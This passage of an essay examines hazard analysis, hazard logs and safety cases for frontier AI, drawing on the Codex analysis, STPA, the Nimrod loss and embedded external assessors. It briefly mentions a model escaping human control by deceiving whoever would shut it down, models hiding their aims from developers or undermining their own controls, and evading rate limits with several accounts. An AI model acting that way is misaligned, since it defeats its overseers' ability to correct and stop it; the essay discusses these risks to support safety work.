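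The E rating depended on Codex being unable to write more than small, tightly specified pieces of code. The team called for continuous testing of Codex's abilities because a more capable model would need a new rating.

### Why a later review left PHA out

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that could help companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at a wide variety of mental tasks. They focused on catastrophic risks, such as the deaths of several million people. They collected over 100 techniques, starting with the international standard IEC 31010 and then searching finance, aviation, the nuclear industry and biological laboratories.

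They dropped techniques that deal only with business risks, neglect rare but extreme events, or check how reliably people perform routine tasks. They also dropped many that engineers had developed to assess hardware. From the rest, they favoured techniques that can handle interacting causes, combine the views of different people and clarify what may happen in future. Ten remained:

| Technique | What the analysts do | Recommendation |
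|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomies and typologies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strong |
| Delphi technique | Collect expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strong |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by consequence and likelihood | Strong |
| Scenario analysis | Imagine several futures and look for risks in each | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Work back from a bad event to its causes | Recommended |
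| Causal mapping | Draw how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Draw an event's causes, consequences and controls | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Ask experts how one event changes the odds of others | Encouraged |
| System-theoretic process analysis | Look for ways in which controls could fail to prevent harm | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Answer set questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |

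PHA isn't on the list, although Koessler and Schuett cite the Codex analysis as an example of it. They describe PHA as collecting hazards from historical data, expert forecasts and brainstorming, and they rejected it as "relatively superficial" because it doesn't offer a very specific or structured approach.

This description fits the preliminary hazard list better than a full PHA, in which analysts also rate each hazard and propose controls. Two of the three techniques that Koessler and Schuett recommend most strongly, risk taxonomies and risk matrices, are part of a PHA. The six groups of sources for Codex are a simple taxonomy, and the risk index is a risk matrix. Their objection therefore applies mainly to the search for hazards. It is partly right there, because a heading such as "alignment" shows analysts where to look but not what to ask.

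Koessler and Schuett also see weaknesses in the techniques they favour. Taxonomies take a lot of work (Google DeepMind's taxonomy of language-model risks has 23 authors) and will probably still miss something, so they advise companies to keep at least two for catastrophic risks and review them every three to six months. Matrix ratings depend on how finely the analysts divide the hazards. If the Codex team had split "buggy code" into ten kinds of bug, each would have been rarer than bugs in general. One entry rated 2B could have become ten rated 2C, which would have removed the order to stop even though no controls had been added. Koessler and Schuett therefore recommend a consistent level of detail. They also suggest adding a "global" category above catastrophic, which would at least separate one death from a worldwide disaster.

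None of the ten techniques covers record-keeping. Koessler and Schuett leave how companies should document their results to further research, though they mention risk registers as the traditional tool and newer ones such as model cards, which describe a model's properties. A company that followed their advice would find and rank its risks but would still have to work out how to keep a hazard log.

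### STPA: asking how each command could go wrong

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) offers a more specific way to search. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. Koessler and Schuett explain it with the brakes of an aircraft:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths or a damaged aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the aircraft leaves its runway.
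2. They turn each hazard into a constraint. Here, the aircraft must stay on the runway.
3. They draw a diagram of who or what controls the brakes. It includes the flight crew, the automatic braking system and the hydraulic controller, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives.
4. They ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong for the situation or badly timed, or it might last too long or stop too soon. For example, the crew might not brake by hand when the automatic system brakes too weakly or not at all.
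5. They look for causes. When the anti-skid system operates, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero, which can give the controllers a false picture of what the aircraft is doing.

An engineer looking only for broken parts could easily miss the last problem. The questions in step 4 resemble those about software commands in a military PHA, but STPA analysts also ask them about people.

Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies use STPA before training an unusually capable model. The loss would be the model's escape from human control, and the controllers would include engineers, managers and automatic shutdown mechanisms. One unsafe action would be failing to shut the model down, perhaps because it had deceived the person responsible. But they only "encourage" STPA, which is complex and slow to learn. Its advantage over older methods is also disputed, since it may find different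 causes rather than more of them. They advise companies to start with bow tie diagrams and save STPA for complicated problems.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, is more enthusiastic and finds that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured methods may miss. This finding comes from one worked example, and Mylius recommends trying the method on a real system with information from its developers. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. They would then have to question the people who know the system and draw its full control structure, even to study a single loss, and the results would still depend on expert judgement. As evidence that the effort is manageable, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects and concluded that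 an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### What developers disclose about their search

In early September 2025, Mylius found that the leading AI companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting in their safety frameworks, but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Later that month, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its assessments included "systematic risk identification". According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers its models' characteristics, abilities and tendencies, along with internal risk taxonomies, staff expertise and outside research. It then develops specific scenarios in four areas and continues to check whether there should be others. The company acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

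OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) that it uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify risks and develop scenarios. It draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on advice from academics, industry bodies and governments. It estimates severity and probability for three of its four risk areas, and is still working out how to assess the fourth, harmful manipulation.

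Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish regular risk reports that explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess and how much risk remains after its controls. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned models includes the explicit claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", which at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

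All three companies now disclose more about what goes into the search for hazards and which dangers they study. But when OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe how they identify risks, they list sources of information rather than a sequence of questions like those in STPA. An outsider can suggest a missing danger but can't repeat the search to see whether that danger should have turned up.

### Rating something that has never happened

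A railway can count how often its doors open on the wrong side, and a developer can count bugs in a sample of generated code, but an unprecedented disaster has no past cases to count. A few years without one are very weak evidence that it is unlikely. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were the same every year, five years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 45%. Showing that the annual chance was below one in a million, the military standard's optional threshold for Improbable, would take about three million such years. In reality, the chance would also change with each new generation of models.

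The Codex team could still justify an E because the model plainly lacked the necessary ability. This reasoning works only while a model keeps failing the tests. Once it passes, the tests show that someone could misuse the ability, but not how likely anyone is to do so. Tests also give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because the company couldn't rule it out. Anthropic expresses many of its conclusions in words, for example that it is "very unlikely" its tests have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. Words avoid false precision, but readers may interpret "very unlikely" quite differently.

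Koessler and Schuett suggest consulting experts through the Delphi technique. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers share these anonymously, and the experts may then revise their estimates. This repeats, usually for two to four rounds, until the group agrees or people stop changing their minds. For near-term forecasts and known quantities, the results are usually more accurate than an average of individual guesses or an unstructured discussion.

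Koessler and Schuett found only one long-term study, a 30-year forecast about the American mental health profession, in which participants correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen. Forecasting unprecedented events is even harder, and outside experts may need confidential information that a company won't share. Experts may also agree only because they all rely on the same few arguments. Koessler and Schuett still think companies should attempt numerical estimates, because numbers make concerns more concrete and easier to compare.

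They also suggest replacing likelihood in the matrix with vulnerability, rated high, medium or low. Analysts would mainly ask whether controls exist and how well they work, and might also consider how fast the harm would develop. For the third Codex row, analysts could test whether the rate limits stop someone who opens several accounts, instead of guessing how many malicious groups want help with weapons software. Koessler and Schuett describe opening several accounts as one way around such limits.

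Engineers can investigate that question, and the answer shows them what to fix. But a weakness that nobody would exploit could get the same "high" rating as one that criminals try to exploit every day. This also makes it hard to apply ALARP, the test Khlaaf and colleagues recommend for choosing controls, because nobody can say how much a control would improve safety without some estimate of how likely the accident is.

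## Keeping the log current and using it in a safety case

The 2022 rating of 1E for malicious groups using Codex to build weapons depended on the model being unable to write more than small pieces of code. Coding agents can now write far more. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Anthropic's model Claude, with one engineer supervising, ported Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs and had about 535,000 lines of code.

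### Rerating the Codex entry

Suppose the developer had kept this entry in its log and now had to rate it for a current model. The Bun port removes the reason for an E but doesn't settle which letter should replace it. A port starts from a working program that shows what the new one must do, which a group writing weapons software from scratch may not have. Nor is the port evidence of how many malicious groups would try. The D and C ratings below are therefore only an illustration, with decisions taken from the 2022 matrix:

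| Probability | Before controls | After controls, if they lower severity to 3 | After controls, if they change nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (the 2022 rating) | 1E: management review | 3E: management review | 1E: management review |
| D (illustration) | 1D: upper management decides | 3D: management review | 1D: upper management decides |
| C (illustration) | 1C: stop | 3C: upper management decides | 1C: stop |

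At C, unlike at E, the company has to stop unless the controls really lower the severity. If they do, its executives may go ahead. The controls should also be reviewed again, because one of them limited the generation of nested and helper functions, and an agent that ports a program as large as Bun has to write such functions constantly. A company selling that agent would probably have dropped the limit.

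The 2022 team called for continuous testing, but a general call doesn't tell anyone which result should reopen which rating. An entry that depends on a model's limits should record the limit and the test result that would disprove it. For the Codex hazard, the extra fields might look like this:

| Field | Entry (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Capability assumption | The model can write single functions but not programs with several interacting parts |
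| Test | 20 programming tasks with several interacting parts, repeated for every new model and every new agent tool |
| Reopen the rating when | The model completes 2 of the 20 tasks |
| Controls to recheck | Rate limits; limits on nested and helper functions |

The threshold is set low to leave time to act before the model can do most of the tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes a similar margin in its sketch of a safety case for one of the most capable general-purpose models. The margin allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for some further training. Once the model passes this margin, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. The British procedure for hazard logs already requires an update when new information about a known hazard comes in, and a disproved assumption about the model's capabilities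 counts as such information.

### The Nimrod: a fatal hazard left open

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to his executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct.

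The people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had the fire hazard from this duct on record as H73. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had carried out the first two phases of the work and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task properly. The defence ministry's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave found that it plainly was not.

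In November 2004, a duct of the same kind had burst on another Nimrod, which should have prompted people to review the entry for H73. But many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) describes wider faults in military safety cases. The ministry routinely outsourced them to people with little practical knowledge of the equipment. The Nimrod's safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, yet the crews and engineers at its home base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance.

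His remedy was a single, concise "risk case" for each type of aircraft, backed by a single risk register. The armed services or their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He chose the new name because the document should be about managing risk rather than assuming safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

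Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in the 2017 speech he called them "invaluable" when people use them properly. This is an experienced investigator's judgement, and there is little empirical evidence to test it against. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this but note that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

Someone reading an AI developer's hazard log could look for the same faults:

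| What went wrong with the Nimrod | What to check in an AI log |
|---|---|
| The project team and its adviser signed off work that left many hazards open | How many severe hazards were open on release day, and who accepted the risk of each? |
| The project team rated H73 "Tolerable" on inadequate grounds | Does a new control or test result explain each lowered rating? |
| Crews and maintainers had no part in the work | Have testers, support staff and customers contributed entries? |
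| Trivial and catastrophic hazards got equal attention | Can a reader find the worst hazards within a few minutes? |
| Auditors looked at the process | Has a reviewer repeated any of the tests, or only checked that every field was full? |
| People missed the warning from the burst duct | Do entries change after incidents and new model versions? |
| People relied on 30 years of flying | Does any low rating rest only on the absence of past accidents? |

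An open entry isn't a fault in itself. A reader should probably be more suspicious of a log for a new general-purpose model if it has no open entries.

### From a log entry to a safety argument

The log lists the hazards that a safety case must address and points to the evidence for each control. According to the Ministry of Defence's safety case procedure (2007), the evidence may be spread over many places, but the team must keep it traceable.

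*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of how much can depend on one hazard log entry. A machine-learning system recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. One hazard is a sudden change of dose, which can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. In a comparison of 2,160 cases, clinicians had made a large dose change in 3%, while the system recommended one in 35%. Retraining the model with information about relative changes in dose and a penalty for large changes reduced its figure to 8%.

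A log entry for this hazard would contain the first measurement, the retraining as a control, and the 8% that remained. The safety case would still need a reason to accept 8%, which is more than twice the clinicians' rate. The reason might be that some of the large changes were medically justified, or that a doctor would check every recommendation. Either reason would need its own evidence.

Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), which Haddon-Cave summarises, that some safety cases skip this step. They claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log, when the real argument is less straightforward. That claim would hide the 8% in the sepsis example and the unexplained fall in severity from 1 to 3 in the Codex example. Because it covers only identified hazards, it also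 leaves out every hazard the team failed to find, which for a general-purpose model could be most of them.

A safety case can give each serious hazard its own claim and state what remains uncontrolled. Haddon-Cave agreed with Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid that the claim should be "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". They also advised teams to write the safety case during development rather than reconstruct it years later. If a developer started the log before training, the team would not need to reconstruct the case, because the log would record what they knew when they made each decision.

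### What the frontier AI proposals include

The main proposals for frontier AI safety cases all require developers to identify risks in some form, but they differ on whether anyone must keep a running record of those risks.

Buhl and colleagues' 2024 sketch, written before the method had any track record in frontier AI, includes a "risk identification report" but doesn't name a hazard log. The report covers the method of the search, the categories of risk and outside verification. This would answer part of Kelly's objection, because a reviewer could see how the developer had looked for hazards. A log would also show which hazards people found after the report was written and what they did about them. Buhl and colleagues do want developers to keep records during development and to update the safety case after release, at regular intervals and after events such as a new jailbreak (a way of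 getting round a model's safeguards).

Their sketch rests on an "inability argument", the claim that a system is safe enough because it can't cause serious harm even if it tries. The E rating for Codex rested on the same reasoning. Buhl and colleagues expected such arguments to become less useful as models improved. Developers would then have to show that their controls work or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities. Many hazard log entries will therefore need a different kind of evidence, which repeating the old test won't provide.

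The sketch also gives an illustrative target of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Developers couldn't demonstrate this from experience alone. Buhl and colleagues suggest that early safety cases may use qualitative goals.

Habli and colleagues address the completeness of the hazard list more directly, though they don't name a log either. Their argument for a whole system, such as a driverless car or a hospital service, includes a separate argument for trusting the list, which covers how the team generated, reviewed and updated the hazardous scenarios. For a general-purpose model without a specific use, they organise the argument by capability. The developer has to show either that a capability can't lead to unacceptable outcomes or that controls reduce the risk.

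They compare dangerous capabilities to common cause failures, in which one fault affects many systems at once. This suggests that the model's developer could keep one entry for a shared weakness, such as a tendency to drop the word "no" from medical notes, and each hospital's log could link to it. If an update made the weakness worse, every hospital would know which of its ratings to review. These links would need agreements between the companies, like those for shared hazards on the railways.

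Habli and colleagues also want a "dynamic" safety case, which changes as evidence comes in and as the system or its surroundings change. They concentrate on the structure of the argument and leave the updating mechanism to other work. A hazard log could provide much of that mechanism if each entry listed the tests and safety performance indicators that can reopen it and the safety case claims that depend on it.

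Of these proposals, only the one by Feakins and colleagues mentions hazard logs by name, and only briefly. It describes them as a way to keep track of the hazards that a company must mitigate, and considers frontier AI developers "in some ways" well placed to keep such logs. Developers already publish test results, articles on safety concerns, and system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards at release. These would be useful raw material for a log, but a reader of successive system cards can't easily follow one hazard from model to model, see who owns an unfinished control, or learn why a concern in last year's card is missing from this year's.

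More broadly, they criticize work on frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. A hazard log suits this view because it can record a choice of training data or a change of training method as a control, long before a model is ready to release.

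But their own worked example considers only two dangers: that the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that it hides its real aims from its developers. The example uses controls on these two dangers to support the claim that the system does not cause a catastrophe. This is fine as an illustration of the method, but a developer who copied it would face Kelly's objection. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear which hazardous events developers should include.

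The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases distort people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. A log could help address Greenblatt's concern, since it gives staff somewhere to record bad news before anyone has to argue for a release. This would work only if managers didn't treat each new entry as an obstacle.

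### Who could inspect the log

AI companies are unlikely to publish complete hazard logs, because some entries would amount to instructions for misuse. Outsiders would need an agreement with the company to inspect the full log. Arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 could make such inspections possible.

Outside review of a company's risk argument has a precedent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review, an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and an account of how the two differed. It promised a further update if the public report changed in ways that affected its opinions. A hazard log would let reviewers follow changes to individual hazards in the same way.

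Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six team members have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Dmytro Sizov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture details, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

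With this access, an assessor could compare a log with what is actually happening. For example, they could read that a control is in place, then ask the engineer who runs it whether it was switched on last week.

In November, OpenAI announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The projects are more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will cover training, testing and use inside the company, and may publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment tests.

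OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but also finds that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge.

The limits on time and scope both matter for a hazard log. Transluce is well placed to judge whether an alignment test supports the rating that depends on it, but a hazard from medical advice, for example, would fall outside its review. And an assessor who sees a log only once can't tell whether the company keeps it up to date. Dated copies would help, ideally one from before a model's training, one from release day and one from several months later. The assessor could then check which ratings had changed,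 whether the reasons were good, and whether any entries had disappeared.

Companies and assessors would have to agree on such terms themselves. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Access and independence don't guarantee a careful review, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case shows. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. An assessor could start with the most severe hazards in the log and rerun the tests behind their ratings.
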